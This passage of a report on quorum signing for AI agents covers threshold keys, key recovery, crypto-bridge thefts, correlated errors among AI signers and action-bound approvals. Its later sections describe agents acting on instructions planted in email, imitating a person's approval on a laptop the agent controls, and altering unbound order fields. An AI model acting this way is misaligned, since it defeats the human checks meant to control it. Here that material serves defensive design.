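Combining an old share with a new one doesn't recover the signing key, which is 7 in this example. The purchasing manager still has his old share, 2, and the weights for positions 2 and 3 are 3 and 9. If he stole the finance director's new share, he would compute 3 × 2 + 9 × 3 = 33, which leaves 0 when divided by 11. With the finance director's old share, 5, he would get 3 × 2 + 9 × 5 = 51, which leaves 7, the complete signing key, and it would still work.

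Reissuing shares therefore protects the key only if enough people destroy the old ones. In a group with a k-of-n quorum, at least n − k + 1 people must destroy their old shares, including any copies in backups. For a three-of-five group, that means three people. Raising the quorum doesn't disable the old shares. If the manufacturer moved the same key from two-of-three to three-of-five, two people who had kept their old shares could still rebuild it.

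Nobody can prove that every copy of an old key share has been deleted, though a chip that never releases its share makes copying much harder. The risk that former holders will combine their old shares also grows slowly, because people who would never have conspired as colleagues may leave on bad terms years apart, each with an old share still on a laptop. With multisignatures, a former signer's key becomes useless once verifiers have the new root document, but with threshold keys the only certain remedy is to change the public key.

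Periodic refresh uses the same procedure with the same holders, say once a month. It defeats a patient thief who steals one share in March and another in May, provided the March share had expired before the second theft and he can't find the matching old share. It doesn't repair these situations:

- A thief collected a full quorum of shares between two refreshes and already has the key.
- Malicious software is still running on a holder's machine during the refresh and copies the new share too.
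- The group has lost so many shares that the rest can't reach the quorum, so nobody can carry out the refresh.

IANA applies the same logic to whole keys. A KSK expires thirty days after it leaves service, and staff must destroy each site's copy at that site's next ceremony. The policy forbids keeping an archive copy.

### When too many keys are gone

If a three-of-five group loses three keys, it loses its root, because the two remaining signers can't approve a new root document or reissue shares. Once existing grants expire, every trading partner needs a new first copy of the root document.

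A firm is more likely to lose three or more keys through slow neglect than in a single disaster. Suppose each key has a 2% chance of being lost each year, independently of the others. If nobody checks for five years, each key has a 9.6% chance of being gone, and the chance of losing at least three is about 0.76%. If the firm checks once a year and replaces any missing keys, the five-year chance of losing at least three falls to about 0.04%. IANA's policy includes such a check, requiring every holder of a share of the backup key to prove once a year that they still have it.

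A firm can also prepare for the loss itself. It can create spare shares, either by giving them to more people or by putting copies in a safe. It can appoint recovery guardians, who take no part in everyday signing but can help restore a lost key or share. Or it can set up a separate recovery quorum with authority to replace the whole list of signers. Every one of these changes who can take control:

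| Arrangement | Losses that destroy the root | Who can take control |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5, no recovery | 3 keys | any 3 signers |
| 3 of 7, with two extra holders | 5 keys | any 3 of the 7 |
| 3 of 5, copies of all shares in a safe | 3 shares and the safe | any 3 signers, or anyone who opens the safe |
| 3 of 5, each share also split two-of-three among the same guardians | 3 shares and 2 guardians | any 3 signers, or any 2 guardians |
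| 3 of 5, with a separate 4-of-6 recovery quorum | 3 signers' keys and 3 recovery keys | any 3 signers, or any 4 recovery holders |

Guardians are the easiest part of recovery to get wrong. If the founder chooses her sister, the firm's lawyer and an IT contractor, any two of them can rebuild her share, which is only one of the three a thief needs. But if all five signers choose the same three people, any two of those guardians can rebuild every share and take over the root. The signers may never notice, because each chose separately and each choice was reasonable on its own.

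A waiting period helps when recovery replaces a key rather than revealing the old one. The guardians announce the new key, and it takes effect only after, say, two weeks, during which the founder can object. But a thief who holds her current key can also object and block the recovery she needs. Removing the current key's power to object leaves her exposed to dishonest guardians whenever she can't be reached for two weeks.

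DNSSEC separates everyday use from recovery more strictly. The officers who activate the KSK hold no recovery shares. Seven other people do, and five of them, rather than three, must take part to restore the key that decrypts the backups. Five who conspired would have only that key, and would need accomplices inside to get the encrypted backups from the safes.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 people who now serve as officers or share holders, and another 12 as backups. Only four of the 21 have served since 2010, three of them as share holders. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky held a recovery share until 2021, the year he died, and David Lawrence took over the position in 2022. Recovery can still go ahead during such a gap because it needs only five of the seven shares. The policy also requires written procedures for the permanent loss of two to four shares and for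 the loss of more than four. If the hardware still works, it still contains the backup key and can export a new set of shares. Losing every copy of the KSK would require a new key and all the resolver work involved in moving to it.

The arcanesys draft design for server fleets relies on fewer people. Three operators each hold one share of the organisation's root key. To sign, two of them must combine their shares to rebuild the key, which briefly exposes it on the machine they use. The design treats one lost share as routine and replaces it at the next planned ceremony. If two shares were lost, the operators would have to create a new root key and enrol every server again, for which arcanesys allows 24 to 48 hours.

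### NostrAgent's committed successors

Agents' own keys also need replacing, usually faster than a ceremony allows. *NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) describes an identity system for agents on Nostr, the messaging network in OpenAgents' plan. Nostr's servers, called relays, store and forward signed messages but can't forge them.

NostrAgent prepares for the theft of a key before it happens. When an operator creates an agent's identity, the published declaration includes a hash of the next public key, while the next key itself stays secret. To replace the key:

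1. The old key signs a notice that it has been replaced.
2. The new key signs a declaration that names the old key, together with a proof that covers both keys and the time.
3. Verifiers hash the new public key and reject the change if the result differs from the hash published earlier.
4. After a grace period, by default one hour, verifiers reject anything signed with the old key.

A thief who has only the current key can't make his own key the successor, because it doesn't match the hash. In tests, the software rejected the competing replacements that Larsen and Moghaddam tried. But identity declarations are replaceable messages, so the thief can sign a newer one containing a hash he chose. The protection therefore holds only for verifiers that have stored the earlier hash and reject the new one.

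Withdrawing a grant is simpler. The issuer republishes it under the same label, marked as revoked. A verifier that checks up the delegation chain finds the revoked grant and rejects everything below it. In the test system, which had three relays on local machines, the median time was 337 milliseconds for a revocation to appear on all three and 236 milliseconds to replace a key. These times exclude delays on the public internet. Relays don't share messages with one another, so a verifier that asks only relays that missed the revocation will keep accepting the grant, as will one that relies on stored copies.

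The paper is inconsistent about what happens to existing grants when a key changes. When describing the mechanism, Larsen and Moghaddam write that an operator can replace agent A's key without losing the authority A has passed to agent B, but in their discussion they write that the change invalidates grants signed with the old key and that someone must reissue them. Their test supports the second account, because the software invalidated the old grants and accepted new ones. In the bearings example, agent B couldn't place orders until agent A had signed B's €4,000 grant again. During the grace period, the thief's signatures also remain valid.

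The operator's key is the root of the system, and NostrAgent assumes that the operator keeps it safe. An operator who loses the current key but still has the successor can recover, although the grants need new signatures. If both keys are lost, agents can keep working until their existing grants expire, but nobody can revoke or renew those grants. The operator has to start again with a new identity, and trading partners have to learn of it some other way. A thief who has both keys can permanently replace the operator, which Larsen and Moghaddam call irrecoverable.

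A firm could reduce the risk by storing the two keys in different places under different people's control. NostrAgent also uses Schnorr signatures, so in principle a group could create the operator's key by distributed key generation and sign with shares of it. The published tests don't cover that arrangement.

### What a small organisation can afford

Hardware keys cost tens of euros each, so a small manufacturer can give five signers separate keys for a few hundred euros. Its purchasing department's three servers can generate and refresh their key shares without anyone's help. The manufacturer doesn't need two guarded sites or 33 outside volunteers, which it couldn't arrange anyway.

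The easiest protection against lost keys is a yearly check. One person sends out a new random number, everyone signs it with their hardware key, and the group replaces any key that is missing a signature. This takes less than an hour and finds most lost keys while there are still three signers to approve a new root document.

If the root document lists both the founder's everyday hardware key and her spare, a verifier that counts distinct keys will count her twice, so she needs only one colleague to reach a threshold of three signatures. It is safer to leave the spare off the list and have the other signers add it if she loses her everyday key.

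Whether to set up a separate recovery quorum depends mainly on how many verifiers would need a new root. A manufacturer with a dozen suppliers could lose every key and rebuild with a dozen visits or telephone calls, as long as someone has kept an up-to-date paper list of whom to contact. That may be less work than finding six reliable outsiders and checking every year that they still have their keys. A firm that has built its public key into thousands of machines in customers' factories is closer to ICANN's position, so the outsiders are worth the effort.

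## How independent the signers are

A quorum loses much of its value if several keys can fail for the same reason. The loss is easiest to see by comparison with signers who share nothing.

### The chances of theft and deadlock

Let p be the chance that an attacker compromises any given key within a year, and q the chance that any given signer is unreachable when the firm needs a signature. If the signers are independent, the chance that an attacker gets at least k of the n keys is

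P(compromise) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i signers out of n. A deadlock needs n − k + 1 unreachable signers, so its chance is

P(deadlock) = Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = n − k + 1 to j = n.

Suppose p is 5% and q is 10%. Nobody has measured these rates for the signers of an agent fleet, so only the comparison between rules matters. In a three-of-five quorum, the chance that exactly three keys fall is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. Including the chances that four or five fall brings the total to 0.116%.

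| Rule | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| One signer | 5% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five signers makes both theft and being unable to sign far less likely than relying on one signer. Requiring all five almost rules out theft, but the firm would then be unable to sign about 40% of the time. Theft can do more lasting harm, since an unreachable signer usually comes back but the firm may never recover stolen money. A firm that can wait a day for a new grant might reasonably prefer four of five.

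### One event that reaches everyone

A common-cause failure is one event that compromises or disables several signers at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an event that exposes all five keys, such as a malicious update to the signing program they all use. If c is the chance of that event, the total becomes

c + (1 − c) × P(compromise) = 1% + 99% × 0.116% ≈ 1.1%.

The risk of theft under three of five is now nearly ten times higher, and almost all of it comes from the shared event. Moving to five of nine would cut the independent risk from 0.12% to 0.003%, but the total only from 1.1% to 1.0%, because extra signers do little about the shared event. Halving the chance of that event, with the original five signers, would bring the total down to about 0.6%.

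The 1% is as much a guess as the other inputs, and it is harder to estimate from experience, because a firm may go for years without such an event. It can at least look for what might cause one:

| What the signers share | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Employer | The firm orders its staff to sign, or one break-in reaches all their keys |
| Administrator | Whoever manages the five laptops can install software that uses the keys |
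| Device maker | A flaw in one model of hardware key exposes every copy of it |
| Signing software | A bad update reaches everyone, or a false display misleads them all |
| Cloud provider | One stolen login exposes the keys, or one outage cuts them off |
| Jurisdiction | A court order or police raid reaches every signer in the country |
| Personal loyalty | Friends and relatives of the founder sign because she asks them to |

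The firm can count the signers who share each cause. If the number reaches k, a single event may be enough to get a forged grant approved. If it reaches n − k + 1, a single event can block every new grant. Both limits are three in a three-of-five quorum, so no cause should cover more than two signers. Two device makers aren't enough for five signers, because one of them must have supplied at least three devices.

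Who employs the signers is harder to change. Four of the manufacturer's five signers work for it, and the fifth, its lawyer, depends on it for fees. If three outsiders replaced three of the five, no employer would account for more than two signers, but the outsiders could then change the root document without anyone at the firm signing. A similar problem arises between organisations in MolTrust's protocol, which puts caps on related parties.

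### Ronin, Harmony and Multichain

Quorums have come under heavy attack at cryptocurrency bridges, which let people use assets from one blockchain on another. Many bridges require several keys to approve a withdrawal, and as Algithami notes, whoever can use a blockchain signing key controls the assets directly. These cases show how quorums fail but not how often, because only the failures make headlines.

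Ronin is the blockchain behind the online game Axie Infinity. Its bridge had nine validators (servers that each held a signing key), and any five could approve a withdrawal. On 23 March 2022 an attacker used five of the keys to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token whose value tracks the dollar. Fortune (2022) put the loss at about $620 million.

The game's developer, Sky Mavis, controlled four of the nine validators. Ronin's postmortem, *Back to Building*, traces the attack to a single employee who fell for a targeted phishing message. The attacker used that employee's access to reach the company's systems and its four validators, then got the fifth signature needed through the Axie DAO, a separate organisation associated with the game. The DAO had let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf in November 2021 to cope with a rush of users. The arrangement ended in December, but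 nobody revoked the permission.

Sky Mavis itself held four of the nine keys, one short of a quorum. If each key again has an illustrative 5% chance of being stolen independently, a thief has a 0.003% chance of collecting five. If one break-in yields four keys together, the chance rises to about 1.1%, because the thief needs only one of the remaining five. If the same break-in also yields the fifth signature, the chance is 5%, the same as with one signer. A firm counting the links between its signers therefore has to check who can obtain each signature, as well as who holds each key.

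Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), a running series of updates, names the small number of validators as the root cause of the breach. This is only partly convincing, because more validators would have helped only if Sky Mavis's systems couldn't reach them. The company planned to expand to 21 validators and eventually to more than 100. In the meantime it raised the quorum from five of nine to eight of nine, as Fortune (2022) also reported. It had chosen five because some validators fell behind the rest of the network or got stuck. If each of nine signers is independently unreachable 10% of the time, an eight-of-nine rule deadlocks 23% of the time, compared with 0.09% for five of nine.

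The quorum also didn't help anyone notice the theft. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and discovered the loss six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether.

Harmony's Horizon bridge lost about $100 million three months later. According to the security firm Halborn, the bridge required only two of five signatures, and the attacker stole two keys. This rule is weak even when the signers are independent. It favours availability so heavily that, with the 5% figure, it only about halves the risk of relying on one person.

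Security Affairs quotes a statement in which Harmony said that it had encrypted its keys with both a passphrase and a key management service, and that no single machine had access to several unencrypted keys. But Harmony stored all the keys itself, and the attacker decrypted several. *Kill Chain*, by the security writer diffuser, relays Harmony's explanation that someone had tricked at least one developer into installing malicious software on a laptop, and that the attacker then got into the company's servers. Harmony is the only source for those details. The attribution to North Korean hackers has more support, since CoinDesk's *FBI* (2023) reports that the bureau blamed them, as it had for the Ronin theft.

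Separation can also fail because several keys are stored in one place. LeoDex's *Humanity Protocol's $36M Exploit* reports that another project kept several of the keys to its bridges on one employee's laptop. The bridges were then about as secure as that laptop, despite the multisignature.

Multichain's bridge spread signing across several servers using multi-party computation, the family of methods that includes threshold signatures. The Fantom Foundation, a customer, contends that Multichain's terms promised servers "incapable of one-person control". But Blockworks' *Multichain* reports that after Chinese police detained the chief executive, Zhaojun, in May 2023, the company said all the servers ran under his personal cloud account. The cryptography may have worked as designed, with the key shares on separate servers that one login controlled.

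The detention also caused a deadlock. The police had taken Zhaojun's computers, phones and hardware wallets. The Block reports that the usual transaction signers lost access to the servers, so the project couldn't at first fix its technical problems. Multichain had the drawbacks of both arrangements, because one person's account could control the funds and his arrest could stop the work.

On 7 July 2023, more than $127 million left the bridge. Who moved it remains in dispute. In the team's account, summarised in Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China*, an unknown party made the first transfers, and Zhaojun's sister moved about $107 million more a few days later to protect it. Fantom's chief executive told DL News that he couldn't rule out someone connected with Multichain. In *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024),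 the Singapore High Court awarded Fantom about $2.2 million, but Multichain hadn't taken part in the case. The judge relied mainly on Fantom's account and made no finding on whether its allegations were true.

Threshold signatures hide who controls the shares, so a trading partner would have needed to know who paid for Multichain's servers and who could log in to them.

### Spreading keys under one operator

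Nucleus' *Split-Trust*, a guide to open-source software for recording agents' actions, explains how operators should separate their servers. Its signers are witnesses, programs that countersign snapshots of an agent's log. A witness signs a new snapshot only if it extends the last one that witness signed, so someone who breaks into the main server and deletes an entry can't get the shortened log countersigned.

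The guide recommends one witness in each failure domain, meaning a part of the system that can fail without taking the others down. Each witness should have its own region, cloud account and key store, and preferably a different cloud provider from the others. In its example, one witness runs on Amazon's cloud in Virginia, one on Google's in Europe and one on a third provider, Fly. A verifier requires signatures from two of the three.

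Operators can also nest groups, for instance by requiring one of two European witnesses and one of two American ones. A thief who takes both European keys then still needs an American one, whereas two keys would be enough under a plain two-of-four rule. But an outage across Europe stops everything, while a two-of-four system could keep working with the American pair.

Because its signers share an employer, the manufacturer could use a nested rule that requires two of four employees and one of two outsiders to sign each grant, so that neither group can act alone. With the earlier inputs and a 1% chance of an event that exposes every employee's key but no outsider's, the risk of theft is about 0.23%, compared with 1.1% for a three-of-five rule when one event can expose all the keys. The chance that absences cause deadlock rises from 0.86% to 1.4%.

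Nucleus promotes its design as one an operator can use "alone, with zero counterparties". Three cloud accounts protect the operator against a breach or failure in one of them, but the operator controls all three and can change the witnesses' software or sign with their keys directly. If the operator is a manufacturer, a supplier that doubts its records gains little from three countersignatures the manufacturer controls. The supplier needs at least one witness run by someone else, and a quorum the manufacturer can't reach without that witness.

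The witnesses also run the same program. In the version that Nucleus describes, a witness keeps its record of past snapshots in memory, so it loses the record when it restarts and may then accept an old snapshot as new. Nucleus warns operators to add permanent storage. An operator who forgets to add it will probably forget on all three servers, and one routine update that restarts them could remove the protection from all three at once. Nucleus's registry of which systems accept one another is further from a quorum, because it has one maintainer and one witness. The guide acknowledges that the two could collude to add a false entry.

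### Whether AI systems count as separate signers

AI systems could fill some of the places in a quorum. Each could have its own key on its own server, so their risks of key theft might be as independent as those of human signers. Their judgement may be less independent. If three AI signers misread the same invoice and approve a fraudulent order, the verifier counts three signatures even though all three rest on the same mistake.

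Several copies of one model act almost like a single signer. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models. The models judged factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers that might repeat common misconceptions. When they asked the same model several times, with some randomness in its answers, the median correlation between its errors was 1.00. A majority of three such votes was barely better than a single vote.

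Signers that run different models are more independent than signers that run the same one, but their errors still overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard, pairs of models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33%.

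Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models did too, even those from different companies, so better models won't necessarily be more independent. One pair, from Google and the firm Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two, so a firm that chose them as separate signers would have had no obvious warning that they made the same mistakes.

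Signers can only approve or refuse, so how often models err on the same case matters more for a quorum than whether their wrong answers match. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main set. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected.

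Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. It was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a higher correlation, 0.591, when different small models made rough numerical estimates. At that level, thirty answers are worth 1.65.

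People aren't independent either. Kohli's figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on three sets of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The comparison is biased towards people because the annotators' majority defined the right answer. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have overtaken.

Li and Hai's model of approval shows what correlation does to a quorum. It gives each AI signer a score,

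score = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε,

and the signer approves if the score falls below a cutoff. W is the same for everyone, like a misleading phrase that they all read, while ε differs from one signer to the next. The correlation ρ sets the balance between the two. For models from different families, Li and Hai estimated ρ at about 0.6. (It describes the underlying scores rather than the yes-or-no votes, so it isn't directly comparable with Kohli's φ.)

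Suppose each of five AI signers would approve 20% of bad orders. If they erred independently, all five would approve the same bad order 0.03% of the time. With a correlation of 0.6, the model gives about 3.6%, more than a hundred times as often. Adding signers to a majority vote doesn't solve the problem. Li and Hai show that the error of an ever larger majority approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a) / √ρ),

where a is one signer's accuracy and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For signers who are right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.6 leaves an error of about 14%, however many of them vote. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit.

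The evidence is less clear on how a firm should choose models that err differently. Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company affected how much models' errors overlapped, and *Hidden Clones* (2026), on models that interpret images, proposes that each family of models vote internally and then cast one vote. But after allowing for ability and the type of task, Li and Hai found no clear effect of family on errors in bad cases, and neither did the study of small models. Giving one model different instructions is not a reliable substitute. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a report on competition mathematics, calls the idea intuitive but wrong. The safest course is to test the candidates on the firm's own past orders, including known frauds, and count how often they miss the same ones.

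There is still a case for AI signers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that committees of models have resisted prompt injection better than single models. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. The paper also proves that a committee's majority vote becomes nearly infallible as the committee grows, if each member is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. The measured correlations show that errors are not independent for the models tested so far, but a second model that catches some of the first one's mistakes may still be worth its small cost.

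Voting can also be less accurate than relying on the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority sometimes outvoted the models that were right. Li and Hai got most of their improvement over majority voting by adjusting the quorum to the relative harm of approving a bad case and refusing a good one. Allowing for correlated errors added less, though it changed the best quorum in about 41% of cases.

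The counting rule suggests that the manufacturer's three-of-five root should have at most two AI signers, even if they come from different companies. The two AIs couldn't approve anything without a person, and the three people could still sign if both AIs failed. A person adding the third signature to two AI approvals should treat those approvals as little more than one opinion.

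## What signers know when they sign

Even independent signers can approve something that none of them intended. Suppose the screens of the manufacturer's founder, finance director and security officer each show a €4,000 order for bearings, but the data they sign raises agent A's monthly budget to €400,000. The supplier's verifier counts three valid signatures and accepts the new budget.

It helps to separate three claims about a signature:

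- **Validity:** someone with access to the private key signed this data.
- **Binding:** the signature covers exactly the action that will run, not a loose description of it.
- **Understanding:** the signer knew what that action was.

Cryptography can ensure that a signature is valid and, in a well-designed system, that it is bound to specific content, but it can't ensure that the signer understands that content. The bearings signatures above are valid and bound to the new budget, but the signers thought they were buying bearings.

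### Three signatures at Bybit

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in ether from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest such theft recorded up to then. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to Reuters' *FBI says North Korea was responsible for $1.5 billion ByBit hack* (2025).

Bybit kept the ether in a multisignature wallet that needed at least three signatures. *A $1.5 billion hack* (Oman Observer, 2025, reprinted from the New York Times) reports that the chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve each transfer. On the night of the theft, they thought they were approving a routine transfer between the company's own accounts, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. Half an hour later, the chief financial officer called Zhou to say that all the ether was gone.

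Bybit's signers saw the false display on a web page run by Safe, a wallet provider. The attackers had altered the page after getting into a Safe developer's computer. A report by the security firm Sygnia, quoted by DL News, traced the cause to Safe's infrastructure and found no compromise of Bybit's own systems. Safe confirmed the findings. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out that all of Bybit's signers used the same page, so one alteration could deceive them all.

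Bybit also used a hardware wallet, a small device that stores a key and has its own screen. In *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* (Communications of the ACM), an investigator from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis says that the signers approved the transaction without verifying the full details on the device. Those details would have been hard to check. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs what typical wallets would have displayed and finds that the real and altered requests looked similar and that neither was easy for a person to read. Zhou said on a live stream, quoted by American Banker, that such a transfer "doesn't exactly show the destination; it shows a lot of code", and he began to say that he hadn't checked everything.

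A signer who noticed something unusual might still have approved the transaction, because Bybit had deliberately made a similar one five weeks earlier.

The three signatures were valid and bound to the transaction that ran, but the signers did not understand what they were approving. If Bybit had required five signatures, it would probably have collected five, since the extra signers would have looked at the same page.

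### Tying a signature to one action

Many approvals given to agents also aren't bound to a specific action. Someone who types "yes" in a chat with an agent, or reads out a one-time code, hasn't signed anything that specifies the action. According to *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), a useful approval must commit to exactly the action that runs, and an attacker who takes over the agent must be unable to produce it.

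European payment rules already require a narrower version of this. The code that authorises a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code.

Kodathala and colleagues extend the idea to everything an agent might do. Their design relies on a gateway, a separate computer that the agent can't reach and that carries out the agent's important actions. With a quorum added, it would handle the bearings order like this:

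1. Agent B proposes an order. The gateway writes it in a fixed format, with fields for the supplier, item, quantity, price and delivery address, so that the same order always produces the same data.
2. The gateway computes a hash of that data. It also gives the request a random number and an expiry time.
3. Each signer sees a description that the gateway has generated from the fields.
4. Each signer's device signs a value that includes the hash.
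5. Once three signatures have arrived, the gateway places the order it stored in step 1, and does so only once.

If agent B changes the delivery address after step 4, the hash changes and the signatures no longer match it. But this protects only the fields in the format. If the format included only the payee and amount, as in the payment rules, agent B could pay the right supplier the right sum and have the bearings sent to a thief's warehouse.

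The random number and the single-use rule stop someone from placing the same €4,000 order twice with one set of approvals. Signers can still approve a class of orders if they state which fields may vary and by how much. For example, they might allow up to four orders before the end of the month, each for at most 500 bearings from one supplier to one address. Every other field must match what they approved.

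Sometimes the founder can specify the action before the agent starts. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) considers agents that request signatures from a hardware keystore, a device that signs without releasing its key. The device can't tell whether a request reflects the operator's wishes or an instruction that an attacker planted in an email the agent has read. The operator therefore registers the hash of the intended document before the agent reads anything from outside, using a command the agent can't call. The system then refuses to sign any other document. If the operator hasn't registered a hash, the system asks a person and treats silence as a refusal.

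This works well if the founder has already written the order. If agent B is to negotiate the price first, there is no final text to register, and somebody has to read the result before it goes out. Sambrook and Sovio describe a general trade-off in which the less an operator can commit to in advance, the more the guarantee depends on a person's judgement at the end.

### A screen the agent can't alter

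That person needs an accurate view of the request. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, prove that software on an ordinary computer can't guarantee one if the agent controls the computer. (The title stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", meaning human approval that an agent can't bypass.)

Suppose everything the founder reads and types passes through a laptop that the agent controls. The supplier sees only what the laptop sends. The agent can work out what the founder would have sent if she had agreed, and send that itself. Any procedure that accepts her real approvals must therefore accept the agent's imitation too. A password doesn't help, because she would have to type it into the same laptop. Breckenridge et al. and Kodathala et al. both report that existing approval steps can fail when the agent has access to them.

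Part of the approval therefore has to take place somewhere else, usually on a separate device. The device must give the founder either a screen that the agent can't read or a way of responding that the agent can't fake. The supplier also has to know that the signing key belongs to a real device and not to the agent. To prove this, the manufacturer can have the device sign a statement about the keys it creates, and the supplier checks that statement against the manufacturer's own trust root.

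A button on the device isn't enough by itself. It sends one bit of information, "yes", and the agent may have chosen the question. Following the classification by Breckenridge and colleagues, the common tools compare as follows:

| What the signer uses | What the verifier learns from a response |
|---|---|
| Code sent by text message or email | Someone who could read the code, possibly the agent, entered it |
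| Security key with a button but no screen | A person pressed the button, perhaps believing it was for another action |
| Device with its own screen and button, and a key its maker vouches for | A person agreed to the action on that screen |
| Phone app that requires a fingerprint and proves it is genuine | The same, as long as nobody has tampered with the phone's operating system |

If a small firm gives each signer a cheap security key with no screen, the signer's laptop controls what a touch approves. For a root document that changes once or twice a year, the signers could compensate by checking the document's hash on a second computer and comparing it by phone. That would be too slow for daily orders, so the people who sign those need a device with a screen or a suitable phone app.

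The screen also has to be readable, as Bybit found. Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit would have been better off with a simpler wallet that could make only the kinds of transfer the company needed. A device can describe a few kinds of transfer in plain words, but not every program that someone might ask it to run. The manufacturer could use one key that signs only purchase orders and another for changes to the root document. The purchasing device could then display "500 bearings, €4,000, deliver to Plant 2", and the verifier would reject any other kind of document signed with the purchasing key.

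A signer may choose to let an agent sign for him. A busy finance director who can copy his key out of the device might give it to an AI assistant to approve orders for him. The verifier couldn't tell the assistant's signatures from his own. If two colleagues gave their keys to the same assistant, one program would control three signatures.

To rule this out, Breckenridge and colleagues require a key that can't leave the device, and evidence from the device's maker that it can't. The finance director could still press the button without reading, but he couldn't claim afterwards that an agent had signed without him. If he loses the device, he has to enrol a new one or have a trusted party restore an encrypted copy, but the prototype doesn't yet include a recovery procedure.

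### Separate software and simulation

Three devices with trustworthy screens may still run the same faulty program. The counting rule for shared causes of failure therefore also applies to programs that interpret requests for the signers. In a three-of-five quorum, no such program should serve more than two signers. Five laptops that all load the same web page don't count as five separate displays.

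At the manufacturer, the security officer could read the raw request with a program from another supplier, on a computer that the other signers don't use, and compare the hash with theirs. This check would have been useful at Bybit, where the page displayed one transaction and submitted another. But the programs have to write the same order in exactly the same format, or the hashes will differ every time and the signers will learn to ignore the mismatch.

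Simulation is another way to find out what a request does. A computer runs the action on a copy of the system and lists what changed. The list has to include changes of control as well as payments. At Bybit, the signed transaction replaced the program that governed the wallet, and the thieves emptied the wallet afterwards, so a simulation that reported only payments would have shown nothing wrong.

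Rivas and colleagues also suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed rules before it runs. A rule that blocks changes to the wallet's program outside planned maintenance is easier to apply than a judgement about whether a transaction looks suspicious. Bybit already had an AI system that checked withdrawals for suspicious patterns. A researcher from the security company Check Point told Communications of the ACM that transactions can look normal to such systems if an attacker has gained access through deception.

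Simulation works best for actions inside a computer system. It can show that a grant raises agent A's budget, but not that a new supplier will take the money and deliver nothing. The result can also go out of date if someone changes the price or a limit before the real action.

### Old approvals and delays

A person may understand a request on Monday and no longer want it on Friday, but an approval that never expires remains valid. Such approvals also let an attacker collect signatures one at a time and use them together when convenient.

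On 1 April 2026, thieves took about $280 million from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain (Garcia, 2026, *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million*). The security firm BlockSec (2026) puts the loss at $285.3 million. Two of the five members of Drift's Security Council had pre-signed transactions that gave the thieves administrative control, which required only two signatures.

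Solana transactions normally expire soon after signing, but BlockSec explains that those used in the Drift hack relied on a feature that kept them valid indefinitely. In a statement quoted by The Market Periodical's *Solana-based Drift Protocol Blames $270 Million Hack on 'Durable Nonce'*, Drift said the thieves had probably obtained the approvals by manipulating the signers or misrepresenting the transactions. If so, the case resembles Bybit's, except that an expiry date might have invalidated the signatures before the thieves used them.

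Quiver Crypto's *Drift Protocol Exploit*, an unsigned account and weaker evidence than the others, adds that Drift had no delay between approval and execution. An expiry date limits how old an approval can be when someone uses it, while a delay gives other people time to object after the approval is complete. The manufacturer could use both for a budget change. Signatures might expire after three days, and once three of the five signers had signed, the change would wait 24 hours while all five received a notice. Any two could cancel it.

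A delay helps only if someone reads the notice. Sky Mavis took six days to discover the Ronin theft, so a one-day wait without an alarm would have made no difference. The delay should apply only to actions that increase what an agent or a signer can do, so the security officer can still block a faulty agent immediately.

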